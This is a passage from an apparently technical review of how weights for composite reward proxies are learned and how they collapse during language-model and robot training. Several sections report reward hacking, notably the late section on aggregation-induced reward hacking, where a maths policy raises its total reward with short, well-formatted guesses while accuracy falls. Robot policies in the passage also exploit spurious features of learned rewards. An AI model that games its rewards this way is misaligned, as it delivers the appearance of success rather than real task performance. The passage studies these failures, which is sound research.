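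This loop is plausible, but its outcome isn't mathematically guaranteed. Training on coverage should also reduce the variation in coverage. Once every summary includes every main point, coverage can't predict people's choices either, so it loses its advantage over the other proxies. The weights then stop changing but stay concentrated. Neglected proxies can also start to vary more, because the reward no longer constrains them. If some long summaries contain invented figures and others don't, comparisons between them provide a lot of information about how much weight factual consistency should get.

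A feedback loop can also form when the credits don't come from people. In *LASeR*, Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2024) used a bandit to choose one of several reward models for each batch of training. A reward model earned more credit when the policy's training loss was lower, meaning the policy had learned to separate the answers that the reward model preferred from those it rejected. A policy already trained on one reward model may learn that model's later preferences more easily, which would raise that reward model's credit again. Nguyen and colleagues warn more generally that a bandit can settle too early on a reward model that looks best at the start.

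### When the loop corrects itself

The opposite loop occurs when a proxy loses credit as it gains weight. Suppose coverage starts with an advantage of 0.1, which shrinks by 0.02 for every ten percentage points of weight that coverage gains, because readers increasingly tire of long summaries. The advantage reaches zero when coverage has 83% of the weight, and the learner settles there. The effective number of proxies is then about 1.4, so a self-correcting loop can still leave the weights rather concentrated.

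Feedback can correct the weights only if readers notice the neglected quality and the learner can connect their reaction to the right proxy. Comparisons make this difficult when every summary is too long, because a person can't vote against both summaries in a pair. Ratings of single summaries are more useful in this case. If average ratings fall as the summaries get longer, and the learner still has ratings of earlier, shorter ones, a regression can attribute the fall to the loss of brevity.

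The correction also has to come in time. Suppose coverage has 98.7% of the weight after 50 updates, when readers begin to object. If brevity now gets 0.7 per update and coverage gets 0.5, brevity gains 0.2 per update and needs 25 updates to catch up. On the assistant's schedule, that takes about 150 training steps, or half the run. Coverage still has most of the weight for much of that time.

Some methods build the correction into the credits by moving weight towards whichever reward is behind. *FedMOA* raises an objective's weight while successive gradients point in similar directions, a sign that there is still steady progress to make, and lowers it when the gradients start to reverse, as they do near convergence. Pasunuru and colleagues tried a two-level version of their bandit. A controller finds the metric with the lowest scaled score, and a bandit responsible for that metric chooses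 which metric to train on to improve it. For question writing, the controller mostly picked ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference text. ROUGE-L's bandit then gave more probability to other metrics, so training on them apparently helped ROUGE-L too. People found the two-level version's questions about as relevant as the simpler bandit's.

Favouring the weakest reward can also make the weights collapse onto a single proxy, because a proxy that can't reach its target keeps gaining weight. In *JudgePanel*, the reward for correct verdicts has a target of 0.95 and a starting weight of 5. If it stayed 0.2 below its target, each update would raise its weight by 7%, and after ten updates, or 50 training steps, the weight would be about 9.8. It would stop growing only at the upper limit of 10. The rule would raise the weight even if the proxy stayed below its target because it was noisy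 or badly designed.

### Penalties on concentrated weights

Designers can change the quantity that the learner maximises so that a corner is no longer the best point. A common choice is to add entropy, a measure of how evenly the weights are spread:

maximise w1 c1 + ... + wK cK − λ(w1 ln w1 + ... + wK ln wK)

Entropy is zero when one proxy has all the weight and highest when the weights are equal. The number λ sets how much evenness is worth compared with credit. At the best point, moving a little weight between any two proxies must make no difference, so ck − λ ln wk must be the same for all of them. This gives

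wk proportional to exp(ck / λ)

With credits of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 and an entropy penalty of λ = 0.1, coverage gets about 58% of the weight and keeps that share however long training continues. With λ = 0.02, it gets 98.7%. The table shows the same shares after 10 and 50 updates, because T exponentiated updates give the same weights as an entropy penalty of λ = 1/(ηT) on the average credits. Without a fixed penalty, training longer therefore has the same effect on the weights as using a weaker penalty.

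The choice of λ depends on the scale of the credits. If the same credits ran from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, coverage would be ahead by 1 and λ = 0.1 would give it 99.99% of the weight.

An entropy penalty also provides little protection against noise unless the learner averages its credits. With λ = 0.1, one round of noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 changes the log ratio by 4.2, as much as 100 accumulated updates did earlier. Averaging over 100 rounds reduces this change to 0.42, which corresponds to a weight ratio of about 1.5 to 1. *MOA* (2025), on training role-playing agents with several rewards, calculates weights of this exponential form from signals at the current step and compares them in theory with equal weights. Its analysis assumes that the signals, though noisy, indicate which rewards have the largest gradients. If they did not, the weights would mostly follow noise.

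The penalty is a drawback when one proxy really is the best, because it keeps weight on the others. Even if consistency and brevity agree with people no more often than a coin flip, they get a combined 42% of the weight. The penalty has less effect when the evidence is strong. If coverage agreed with people 90% of the time, it would get 96.5% of the weight at the same λ.

### A pull towards prior weights

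The entropy penalty pulls the weights towards equality. Designers who already have an opinion can pull them towards other values instead. If p1 to pK are the prior weights, the solution becomes

wk proportional to pk × exp(ck / λ)

Suppose the designers think the weights should be 0.5 for consistency, 0.3 for coverage and 0.2 for brevity. If coverage is ahead by 0.1 and λ = 0.1, the learned weights are 0.33 for consistency, 0.54 for coverage and 0.13 for brevity.

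The prior has to stay fixed during training. Lu and colleagues penalize distance from the previous weights, so the reference point moves as the weights change. The penalty slows each step but doesn't limit how far the weights can eventually move.

A fixed anchor also stops noise from accumulating. Suppose that before every update, the learner moves the log of each weight ratio 10% of the way back to its prior value. Noise of 0.3 per credit then gives the log ratio a standard deviation of about 0.97, however many updates there are. One standard deviation corresponds to a weight ratio of 2.6 to 1, compared with 70 to 1 after 100 updates without the anchor.

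A wrong prior can do as much damage as a collapse. If the designers give a proxy a prior weight of 1% and λ is 0.1, its credit must exceed that of all the others by 0.46 for it to reach half the weight. Readers' judgements would have to be extremely one-sided to produce a gap that large.

### Minimum weights

Setting a minimum weight is simpler. If each of three proxies must have at least 10%, no proxy can have more than 80%, and the effective number can't fall below about 1.5. A minimum of 20% limits the largest weight to 60% and keeps the effective number at about 2.3 or higher. Optimizing a linear quantity still pushes the weights to a corner of the smaller triangle that remains, where one proxy has the maximum weight and the other two have the minimum.

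*JudgePanel* limits the weight on correct verdicts to between 3 and 10, and each of the other three weights to between 1 and 4. With the most extreme combination (10, 1, 1 and 1), correct verdicts would have 77% of the total weight, and the effective number would be 1.6. *JudgePanel*'s adaptive weights raised accuracy from 89.7% to 91.3% on RewardBench, and from 85.0% to 87.5% on RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to subtle differences between answers. The comparison was with fixed weights, so it doesn't show how much the limits contributed.

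Minimum weights also speed up recovery. If two proxies never fall below 5%, the leader's weight is at most 18 times either of theirs. If one of them starts to gain 0.1 per update, it can catch up in 29 updates, compared with 50 after the unrestricted collapse in the table.

A minimum weight prevents collapse only if it is large enough, and REMOR's was too small. But with many proxies, even a small minimum uses up most of the weight. A minimum of 5% for each of ArmoRM's 19 objectives would leave only 5% to distribute freely, and no objective could have more than 10%. Enough evidence can override an entropy penalty but not a minimum, so a useless proxy keeps its minimum weight even after thousands of judgements against it.

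### Shrinking steps

The learner can also take smaller steps as training goes on. Lu and colleagues prove that the ratio of any two weights stays bounded if the gradients are bounded and the step sizes add up to a finite total, even if training continues forever. For their update, the bound is the starting ratio times exp(2KC²ℓ), where K is the number of objectives, C is the largest possible gradient size and ℓ is the total of the step sizes. The bound can still be very large. With three objectives, equal starting weights, and both C and ℓ equal to 1, it is about 403 to 1.

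Step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on are a common choice, but they don't meet the condition because their total grows without limit. The total grows very slowly, so with credits of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, coverage would have 46% of the weight after 100 updates and 57% after 10,000. Noise also has much less effect, and the ratio falls from 70:1 to 1.7:1.

The drawback of a shrinking step size is that early judgements affect the weights far more than late ones. The first ten updates make up 56% of the total step size over 100 updates, and they rely on judgements of what the policy wrote before it had trained much. If a problem such as excessive length appears only near the end, the weights will hardly change even if readers object to it.

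### Experiments that track the weights

Lu and colleagues trained a language model on maths problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, and plotted the weight on each reward during training. All three weights started at one third. The weight on conciseness quickly fell to about 0.2 and stayed there, and most of what it lost went to accuracy. The weights did not collapse onto a single reward in this run, but the weight on accuracy kept rising, so it is unclear whether they would in a longer one.

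The answers did not get longer when the weight on conciseness fell. With GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm for language models, the method averaged 650 tokens (word pieces) per answer, compared with 831 to 861 for three sets of fixed weights, and matched the best of them on accuracy at 83.6%. Lu and colleagues explain that the model learns to be concise quickly and needs less training on it afterwards, so a falling weight can mean that the model has already learned what the proxy rewards.

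When bandits choose among rewards, the leading reward sometimes changes during training, as in DORB, and sometimes the weight concentrates strongly on one reward. *Dynamic Reward Adjustment in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Counselor Reflection Generation* (2024) plots the weights for a system that writes counsellor replies reflecting back what a client has said. Near round 40, the weight on coherence rose while those on reflection quality and fluency fell. The bandit could also choose to leave the weights unchanged, and the probability of this choice rose sharply at the same time. This option steadies the weights, but it would preserve lopsided weights as well as balanced ones.

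Nguyen and colleagues report the clearest example of concentration. Their bandit chose among four reward models to pick the best of several generated summaries. It used Zephyr the most, 59 percentage points more than the second model, and used the last model less than 3% of the time. Zephyr's share must have been between about 72% and 80%, which gives an effective number of 1.5 to 1.8. This concentration seems justified, because Zephyr alone scored 34.26 on the summarising benchmark, compared with 34.13 for the bandit. The language model was not being trained in this test, so there was no loop between policy and weights.

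Nguyen and colleagues also tested multiplicative weights on a combined reward, a method close to the update in the table. It averaged 74.1% accuracy over three reasoning benchmarks, compared with 73.7% for equal weights and 76.3% for their bandit. They don't report the weights for this version.

None of these systems gets its credits from people. No known published experiment tracks weights learned from sparse human judgements throughout a training run, so there is no direct evidence of collapse under those conditions. REMOR comes closest, but its weights collapsed in a single fit before training, so the policy's output could not have affected them.

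## What goes wrong when human judgements are few?

Learned weights can be badly wrong before any feedback loop starts. Regression has trouble dividing the weight between two proxies that rise and fall together, and with few ratings the errors can be large. Factual consistency and coverage may move together because careful writers tend to do better on both.

### Two proxies with a correlation of 0.95

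Suppose a designer standardises both scores to mean zero and standard deviation one, and the scores have a correlation of 0.95. Readers care about both equally, so the true weights are 0.5 and 0.5. Each rating also contains random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the weight learner fits a linear regression to 80 ratings.

The standard error is the typical size of the error that chance causes in an estimate. For the sum and the difference of the two weights, it is

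standard error of w1 + w2 = σ √(2 / (n(1 + ρ)))

standard error of w1 − w2 = σ √(2 / (n(1 − ρ)))

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, n is the number of ratings and ρ is the correlation. With these numbers, the sum has a standard error of about 0.11 and the difference about 0.71. The ratings determine the sum well because the two scores vary a lot together. They determine the difference badly because one score is rarely much higher than the other.

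An estimate of 0.9 and 0.1 is therefore unremarkable. The two weights have exactly the right sum, and their difference of 0.8 is only 1.1 standard errors from the true value of zero. Chance alone produces a difference at least this large in about one fit in four. In about one fit in six, one of the weights comes out negative. A learner that allows only non-negative weights would set that weight to zero and put all the weight on the other proxy, even though readers value both equally.

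Extra ratings of the same kind reduce the error slowly. Cutting the standard error of the difference to 0.1 takes 4,000 ratings, but would take only 200 if the proxies were uncorrelated. Ratings of summaries on which the proxies disagree are much more informative.

### Harmless until training separates the proxies

The wrong weights make almost no difference on summaries like the ones people rated. Rewards with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 have a correlation of 0.992 with rewards that use the true weights. If the scores are normally distributed, the two rewards rank about 96% of pairs of summaries the same way. The average squared error in predicting new ratings rises by only 1.6%.

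A test on new ratings of similar summaries would therefore miss the mistake. AutoMetrics found that about 80 labels are enough, but it measured how well the combined score predicted people's labels. Prediction can stop improving long before there are enough labels to determine how to divide the weight between similar metrics.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* gives a more general result for comparisons. For pairs like those people compared, with high probability,

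share ranked correctly ≥ share whose true rewards differ by at least k − C / (k² × connectivity)

Connectivity measures how well the comparisons link the outputs, and halving it doubles the error term. C shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. The learned reward still ranks two outputs correctly when their true rewards differ greatly, but its errors may reverse the order when the true rewards are close. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) examines how designers' choice of pairs affects both the connectivity and the size of the reward differences.

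Training moves the policy away from the outputs that people judged. Suppose the learned weights are 0.9 for coverage and 0.1 for factual consistency, while the true weights are 0.5 each. The policy learns to cover more points by guessing at some of them, which raises coverage by 2 standard deviations and lowers consistency by 3. The learned reward rises by 1.5, but with the true weights it would fall by 0.5. The learned reward increases whenever the loss in consistency is less than nine times the gain in coverage, whereas readers would accept only a loss smaller than the gain.

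The 80 ratings don't reliably show how this change affects the reward, because it moves the two scores apart by 5 standard deviations, about 16 times the typical gap between them in the rated summaries. The learner's estimate of the change in reward has a standard error of about 1.8, so even the sign is unclear. A system that tracked this uncertainty could be more cautious, but a single set of weights doesn't record it.

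### Sparsity penalties

Designers who start with many candidate proxies often want to keep only a few. A common method is the lasso, which adds a penalty of λ(|w1| + ... + |wK|) to the squared error and can set weights to exactly zero.

With two standardised proxies, the lasso subtracts the same amount from both weights as long as both stay positive:

λ / (2n(1 + ρ))

With 80 ratings and a correlation of 0.95 between the two proxies, a λ of about 31 subtracts 0.1 from each weight. The estimated weights of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.8 and 0, so the first proxy gets all the weight after rescaling. The second proxy's weight reached zero first because it was smaller, not because the ratings showed that readers don't care about that proxy.

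Moving weight between two nearly identical proxies leaves the lasso penalty unchanged and barely affects the fit, so noise can determine which proxy the lasso keeps. When λ is 80, the lasso drops one of the two equally valued proxies in about half of all samples of 80 ratings, and it is equally likely to drop either one. Refitting the weights on random subsets of the ratings can show whether the lasso keeps the same proxy each time.

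Ridge regression, which penalises squared weights, differs from the lasso by pulling the two weights closer together. With λ at 10, it changes the estimates from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.58 and 0.36. These are closer to the true weights, which are equal in this example. If readers cared only about coverage, the lasso's estimate would be better, but 80 ratings are too few to distinguish these cases reliably.

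### Rules with widely spread ratings

Another way to reduce a proxy's weight uses no human judgements. In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied reward models that score responses on several safety rules, such as a rule against stereotyping people by race or gender. With GPT-4's help, they chose 10 rules from a pool of 100. A language model then rated the responses in about 70,000 pairs on every rule. People had already picked the better response in each pair, so Li and colleagues could check how often each rule's ratings favoured the same response.

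They compared this accuracy with the entropy of the rule's ratings, which here measures how evenly the responses are spread over the possible scores:

H = −(p1 ln p1 + ... + pm ln pm)

Here p1 to pm are the shares of responses that get each of the m possible scores. Rules with higher entropy predicted human choices less well. The correlation was −0.84 on one of the two source datasets, −0.96 on the other and −0.93 on the two combined. These correlations are strong, but each comes from only ten rules.

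ENCORE turns this pattern into weights:

wk proportional to exp(−Hk / τ), with τ = 2 by default

The default τ limits how unequal the weights can be. Since entropy can't exceed ln m, no rule can have more than √m times the weight of another. On a ten-point scale, the largest possible ratio is 3.2, and the effective number of proxies for ten rules can't fall below about 7. A τ close to zero would instead put nearly all the weight on the rule with the lowest entropy.

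Li and colleagues tested the weights on the safety part of RewardBench, using two language models as the basis for the reward model. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each version ranked correctly.

| Weights on the ten rules | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One rule chosen at random | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| Random weights | 84.2 | 80.6 |
| Equal weights | 85.5 | 77.7 |
| Weights from a trained gate | 86.0 | not reported |
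| ENCORE | 88.5 | 83.1 |

ENCORE did best with both models. However, random weights beat equal weights by 2.9 points on the second model, slightly more than ENCORE's lead over random weights. On the first model, most of the gain over equal weights came from one of the five tasks, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. Li and colleagues also found that averaging only the five rules with the lowest entropy was better than choosing rules at random but worse than weighting all ten, which suggests that the noisier rules still contained useful information.

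### What the ENCORE theorem assumes

Li and colleagues also argue that fitting weights with the Bradley-Terry loss would give high-entropy rules negligible weight. Their theorem assumes that such a rule doesn't rate preferred responses higher than rejected ones, and that its weight starts at or near zero. The slope of the loss with respect to that weight then stays near zero, so training barely changes the weight. They add that the same effect reduces the weight of rules that are only partly noisy.

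High entropy doesn't make a rule useless, even though the theorem describes uninformative rules as "maximally entropic". A rule could use every score from 1 to 10 equally often and always give the preferred response the higher score. It would have the highest possible entropy and predict people's choices perfectly. A rule that gave every response a 7 would predict nothing, yet ENCORE would give it the largest weight because its entropy would be zero. Only the correlation across ten rules links uninformative rules to high entropy.

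The theorem also requires enough comparisons for chance patterns to average out. Suppose the difference in a useless rule's scores between two responses has a standard deviation of 1, and β is 1 in the Bradley-Terry model. With 80 comparisons, the rule's fitted weight has a standard error of at least 0.22, so chance alone can give it a substantial weight. With 70,000 comparisons, the minimum standard error is 0.008.

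### When a noisy rule measures something people value

A quality can matter a great deal to readers but be hard to measure, which makes its score noisy. Suppose readers give consistency and coverage a weight of 0.5 each, and the two qualities have a correlation of 0.5. The coverage score is exact, but half the variance of the consistency score is measurement error. Even with unlimited ratings, regression gives consistency a weight of 0.21 and coverage 0.64. These weights are best for predicting ratings of existing summaries, but a policy trained on them is rewarded too little for accuracy. A better measure of consistency would help more than additional ratings.

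A rule that rarely matters can also look useless. If a privacy rule correctly decides 2% of comparisons and is no better than chance on the rest, its overall accuracy is 51%. Distinguishing that from 50% takes about 10,000 comparisons. Dropping the rule would barely reduce benchmark accuracy, but it would remove the only protection against leaking private information.

How informative a score looks also depends on the dataset. *Do reward models encode what their labels claim?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested the 19 scores in ArmoRM, the reward model whose weights vary with the prompt. Only one score predicted human choices better than chance on HH-RLHF, one of the datasets behind ENCORE's correlations, but 17 or 18 did on two more structured datasets. Dropping the 18 scores that failed this test on HH-RLHF would have removed scores that were informative on the other datasets.

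### Rewards that predict choices for the wrong reasons

A learned reward can predict preferences well and still be wrong, even with many comparisons. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested this on simulated robots. Because the tasks had a known true reward, the researchers could generate comparisons automatically and later check whether the policy had done what the reward was meant to encourage.

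Tien and colleagues produced good and bad robot runs by adding different amounts of random movement to a skilled policy. They labelled pairs of runs using the true reward, trained a neural network on the labels with the Bradley-Terry loss to learn a reward, and then trained a new policy on that learned reward. The table shows how well the learned reward predicted 1,770 new comparisons and how often the new policy succeeded. By comparison, policies trained on the true reward succeeded 82.7% of the time at reaching, 99.0% at feeding and 97.0% at scratching.

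| Task | Comparisons | Correct predictions | Success with learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 780 | 93.9% | 4.0% |
| Reaching a target | 7,140 | 96.2% | 5.3% |
| Reaching a target | 52,326 | 96.6% | 10.0% |
| Feeding a person | 780 | 89.1% | 5.7% |
| Feeding a person | 7,140 | 96.0% | 43.7% |
| Feeding a person | 52,326 | 97.6% | 60.3% |
| Scratching an itch | 780 | 86.9% | 0.0% |
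| Scratching an itch | 7,140 | 91.8% | 0.3% |
| Scratching an itch | 52,326 | 92.8% | 1.3% |

More comparisons helped a lot with feeding but very little with the other tasks. With the largest dataset, each learned reward scored the failing policy above the policy trained on the true reward, so poor policy training alone doesn't explain the failures.

In the feeding task, the learned reward used the signed difference in position between the spoon and the mouth in place of the distance between them. In nearly all the training runs, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, where reducing either measure brings it closer. The robot learned to keep moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head, which reduced the signed difference further. The two measures had moved together in the comparisons but stopped doing so when the robot was trained on the learned reward, as consistency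 and coverage did in the summarising example.

In the reaching task, high rewards correlated slightly with fast joint movement. The robot folded its arm and spun at speeds that rarely appeared in the comparisons. Removing joint speeds and other irrelevant inputs greatly improved its performance. The same step didn't help with feeding, because the spoon's position matters there.

Missing inputs caused another failure. In a separate feeding experiment, success fell from 97.3% to 4.0% when the reward model's inputs left out the food. The model gave more weight to the remaining inputs, and the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A composite reward could fail in the same way if readers notice something that none of its proxies measure.

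Noise in the comparisons made the learned rewards worse, though their test accuracy often stayed high. Some tasks were easier, such as a running task whose true reward depends mainly on speed. In that task, only the smallest dataset, with 780 comparisons, produced a clearly misleading reward.

Tien and colleagues also tried two remedies. The first penalised the policy for moving too far from the behaviour in the comparisons, but the policy learned to exploit the penalty as well, and performance got worse. The second resembled an outer loop. In each of 50 rounds, they sampled ten runs from the current policy, added comparisons involving those runs, and updated the reward and the policy. Prediction error stayed very low, but success remained poor. They call this test preliminary, but it shows that new judgements of the policy's own behaviour don't always correct the reward.

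These reward models were neural networks with many inputs, whereas a weighted sum of a few carefully chosen proxies has fewer ways to fail. The labels also came from the true reward, not from people. The experiments show a failure that could also occur when learning metric weights, but they don't measure how often it would.

### Later work on spurious features

The same failure can occur in language models. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes a task where a model had to find the odd one out among five foods. Each training example for one model might contain four fruits and one other food, so the rule "choose whatever isn't a fruit" always worked. When the main category changed, models trained this way often did no better than the 20% expected from guessing. Adding unlabelled examples from the new category helped the model learn the right rule.

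*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) identifies a similar problem in human preference data. In one dataset, people judged helpfulness for one group of prompts and harmlessness for another. The type of prompt therefore always matches the aim of the judgement, and a reward model can confuse the two. A gate that sets the weights from the prompt is particularly at risk.

Some researchers try to separate the features that should affect the reward from those that shouldn't. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) does this for features such as length and style. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) also trains the reward only on features meant to be free of bias and gives theoretical guarantees for the separation.

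Another option is to ask people for the reasons behind their preferences. Xiong and Singh use these reasons to learn weights in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026). For example, a person might explain that they prefer one robot run because it picks up the large box. Training then encourages the reward to depend on that reason instead of whatever else differs between the runs. The paper reports that this method confuses the two much less than existing methods do.

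### When cheap judgements reduce the need for expert ones

Designers often have a few expert judgements and many cheaper ones. Zhu, De Souza and colleagues (2025), in *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?*, ask when the cheaper judgements provably reduce the number of expert ones needed. Their proxy policy follows the cheaper judgements, such as those of student doctors, and the true policy follows those of an experienced doctor. Simply combining 80 expert comparisons with 8,000 from students would produce a policy close to the students', because they supply 99% of the data.

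The December 2024 version of the paper by Zhu and colleagues gives four conditions that together are sufficient:

1. The student gives the same distribution of answers to two cases exactly when the expert does.
2. Every distribution of answers that the expert uses is one that the student uses for some case.
3. A small number of values, D, is enough to describe the student's distributions of answers.
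4. When the student's answers to two cases are similar, the expert's answers are similar too. The distance between the expert's answers is at most a fixed multiple, L, of the distance between the student's.

The student can still be wrong. In the paper's example, two patients have headaches in the morning. The student blames stress and suggests painkillers, while the expert suspects something more serious and orders a blood test. The student's advice is bad, but each doctor treats the two patients alike, so the expert's judgements can correct the advice for the whole group.

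The method first trains a model on the cheap comparisons to group cases and produce answers. It then keeps those parts fixed and uses the expert comparisons to learn a small adapter, which changes the answer assigned to each group. Ignoring smaller factors, the number of expert comparisons that is enough to guarantee an error below ε grows like (c/ε)^D. Without the cheap data, it grows like (c′/ε)^D′, where D′ is the number of values in a general-purpose description of the prompts and is much larger than D. If c/ε and c′/ε were both 10, going from D′ = 10 to D = 3 would reduce this factor from ten billion to a thousand.

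The theorems state how many comparisons are enough for each method, so they don't prove that learning from experts alone needs that many. They also assume that the first stage recovers its parts of the model exactly. The 2024 version contains no experiments.

Each condition causes a different problem when it fails. If untrained raters treat morning headaches like any other headache, the model may group together patients who need different advice. The adapter can then give them only one answer, however many expert judgements it receives. If the cheap data never includes the right treatment, the fixed part of the model may be unable to recommend it. If the student's answers need many values to describe, the method loses most of its reduction in expert judgements. If tiny changes in the student's advice correspond to large changes in the expert's, L is large and the guarantee requires many more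 expert comparisons. Zhu and colleagues wouldn't expect the fourth condition to hold for anonymous crowd workers or hostile raters.

Cheap data may still help when a condition fails, but the guarantee no longer applies. Learning the weights of a composite reward involves a similar trade-off, although the theorems don't cover it directly. The proxies reduce each summary to a few scores, so the learner has only a few weights to estimate. But if two summaries have the same consistency, coverage and brevity scores and one insults the reader, no choice of weights can rank the other higher.

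## Can one proxy take over while the weights stay balanced?

Proxy dominance can occur even when the weights stay equal, because a proxy's influence also depends on how much its scores differ among the answers that the algorithm compares. If the proxies vary independently, proxy k's share of the variance in the composite reward is

wk² sk² / (w1² s1² + ... + wK² sK²)

where sk is the standard deviation of proxy k's scores among the answers to one prompt. Suppose eight summaries of a document have standard deviations of 0.3 for coverage, 0.1 for brevity and 0.05 for factual consistency. At equal weights, coverage accounts for 88% of the variance, brevity for 10% and consistency for 2%. Using these shares in place of the weights gives an effective number of about 1.3.

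A proxy's spread depends on its difficulty as well as its scale. A pass-or-fail proxy with pass rate p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 when half the summaries pass, 0.22 when 5% pass, and zero when all pass or all fail. Hard proxies also give a signal less often. If each summary has a 5% chance of passing, all eight fail for about two thirds of prompts, and the proxy has no effect on the updates from those prompts.

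GRPO then magnifies any remaining variation because it divides by the spread of the group's rewards. If eight summaries differ only by 0.02 in brevity, that difference still produces a full-sized update.

### Unequal reward gains

For checklist rewards, a criterion's influence is its weight times its reward gain, as Fan and colleagues showed. The obvious remedy is to make every gain equal to 1, so that failing answers average 0 and passing ones average 1:

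rescaled score = (score − average score of failing answers) / gain

They tested this under favourable conditions, using labels that recorded which answers satisfied which criteria. The correct ranking orders the answers in a group by how many criteria each one satisfies. The table gives the percentage of groups that each reward ranked without a mistake.

| Judge model | Test set | Raw scores | Equal gains | Clipped scores |
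|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | PointRubric | 75.30 | 70.26 | 77.22 |
| Mistral-7B | RubricHub-6 | 14.87 | 12.39 | 16.11 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PointRubric | 84.89 | 79.14 | 85.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | RubricHub-6 | 36.99 | 21.95 | 42.12 |

Equalising the gains made the rankings worse in all four cases. To explain why, Fan and colleagues split the reward difference between two answers into three parts:

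reward difference = base signal + gain imbalance + residual

The base signal reflects how many more criteria the better answer satisfies. Gain imbalance helps the better answer when it satisfies the high-gain criteria and hurts it when the worse answer does. The residual is noise, which is how far the judge's scores are from its usual scores for passing or failing answers.

Rescaling removes the imbalance but also divides each criterion's noise by its gain. Suppose one criterion has a gain of 2 and noise with a standard deviation of 2, and another has a gain of 20 and a standard deviation of 4. After rescaling, the standard deviations are 1 and 0.2, so the criterion on which the judge separates answers least clearly now adds the most noise. Rescaling also removes imbalance that was helping to rank answers correctly. With Mistral-7B on PointRubric, raw scores ranked 99.00% of pairs correctly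 when the imbalance favoured the better answer, and 86.44% when it favoured the worse one.

Fan and colleagues' remedy, Dual-Center Clipping, limits extreme scores instead. For each prompt, it divides all the judge's scores into a low cluster and a high cluster, choosing the split that keeps scores closest to their cluster's median. It then clips every score to the range between the two medians.

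Suppose summary A satisfies the criteria for consistency and brevity, while B satisfies only coverage. The judge gives A scores of 4, 3 and −5 for consistency, brevity and coverage, and gives B −2, −3 and 12. B wins on raw totals by 7 to 2 because of its very high coverage score. The best split separates the negative scores from the positive ones, which sets the limits at −3 and 4. After clipping, A wins by 4 to −1. The method can fail with so few scores. If B's coverage score were 20, it would form a cluster of its own and the upper limit would be 20. A long checklist makes this much less likely.

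Most of the benefit comes from the upper limit, since clipping only from above ranked 1,004 of 1,964 groups correctly, compared with 1,007 for clipping at both limits. The improvements in ranking were mostly small, but clipping made a bigger difference in training. Fan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on writing tasks with equal weights and three random seeds per method. On WritingBench, where a critic model scores the writing, the model averaged 43.32 before training, 45.83 after training on raw scores and 52.24 after training on clipped scores.

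They also tested unequal weights on a dataset whose correct ranking counts hard requirements three times as much as soft ones. A reward with those same weights ranked fewer groups correctly than one with equal weights in four of ten settings, probably because the reward gains changed the weights' effect. Weights that a small network learned from labelled rankings did better than equal weights in nine of the ten. Fitting weights to labels can therefore compensate for unequal gains, although Fan and colleagues warn that learned weights are prone to overfitting.

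### How easy proxies crowd out a hard one

*Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports training a language model on maths problems with three rewards, each ranging from 0 to 1 and given a weight of 1. The model was rewarded for a correct answer, for the required format (a reasoning block followed by an answer block), and for length, with full marks up to 2,800 tokens and none from 3,000. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. Format and length together rose from 1.187 to 1.883 out of 2, and the answers became much shorter.

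Each of the three rewards was sound on its own, but different combinations of scores can have the same total. A correct, short answer in the wrong format scores 2, and so does a wrong, short answer in the right format. The algorithm uses only the totals, so it reinforces both equally.

A correct answer in the right format and length would still score 3, but the policy can't always produce one. Suppose a careful solution finishes within the limit 60% of the time and is then correct 70% of the time. If unfinished solutions score zero on everything, its average total is 0.6 × (2 + 0.7) = 1.62. A quick guess always meets the format and length requirements and is correct 5% of the time, so it averages 2.05. Training therefore favours the guess, even though the careful solution is correct 42% of the time overall. In this example, accuracy would need more than 52% of the weight for the careful solution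 to score higher. When Yuan and colleagues gave accuracy a fixed 50%, average accuracy on three maths benchmarks was 45.92%, which was higher than the 37.53% with equal weights but lower than the model's 55.92% before training.

Once short answers are common, the policy gets less information about accuracy. GRPO compares eight answers to each problem, and if all eight are wrong, accuracy can't affect the update. At least 9% of groups should contain no correct answer when 25.8% of answers are correct, and at least 47% when 9.0% are correct. These shares are higher if some problems are harder than others. In groups with no correct answer, only format and length determine which answers the algorithm reinforces. Two proxies have taken over, but they act much like one because short answers satisfy both.

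The same can happen when a model answers from documents and gets rewards for correctness and citations. In one example, the retrieved text contained the right name, Rob Davies. The model cited the relevant document and fluently described the Department of Trade and Industry, but never gave the name.

Equal weights don't always have this effect. The fall from 55.92% to 37.53% was for Qwen3-4B-Instruct trained with GRPO. With PPO, an older algorithm that compares each reward with a learned estimate instead of with the rest of the group, the same model scored 54.34%. Equal weights raised the average maths accuracy of DeepSeek-Math-7B, a weaker model, from 8.49% to 15.87%. These are single runs, but they suggest the model and algorithm matter as well as the weights.

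### When more weight lowers the score

Raising a proxy's weight seems the natural way to give it more influence. Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) tested this in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, using models that turn written descriptions into business process diagrams. Their reward combined syntax (following the rules of the notation), readability (mostly how simple the diagram is) and meaning (how closely it matches a reference diagram). The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, which they first trained on example diagrams. The scores are averages over valid diagrams only.

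| Weights: syntax / readability / meaning | Syntax | Readability | Meaning | Valid diagrams out of 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0.926 | 0.934 | 0.594 | 102 |
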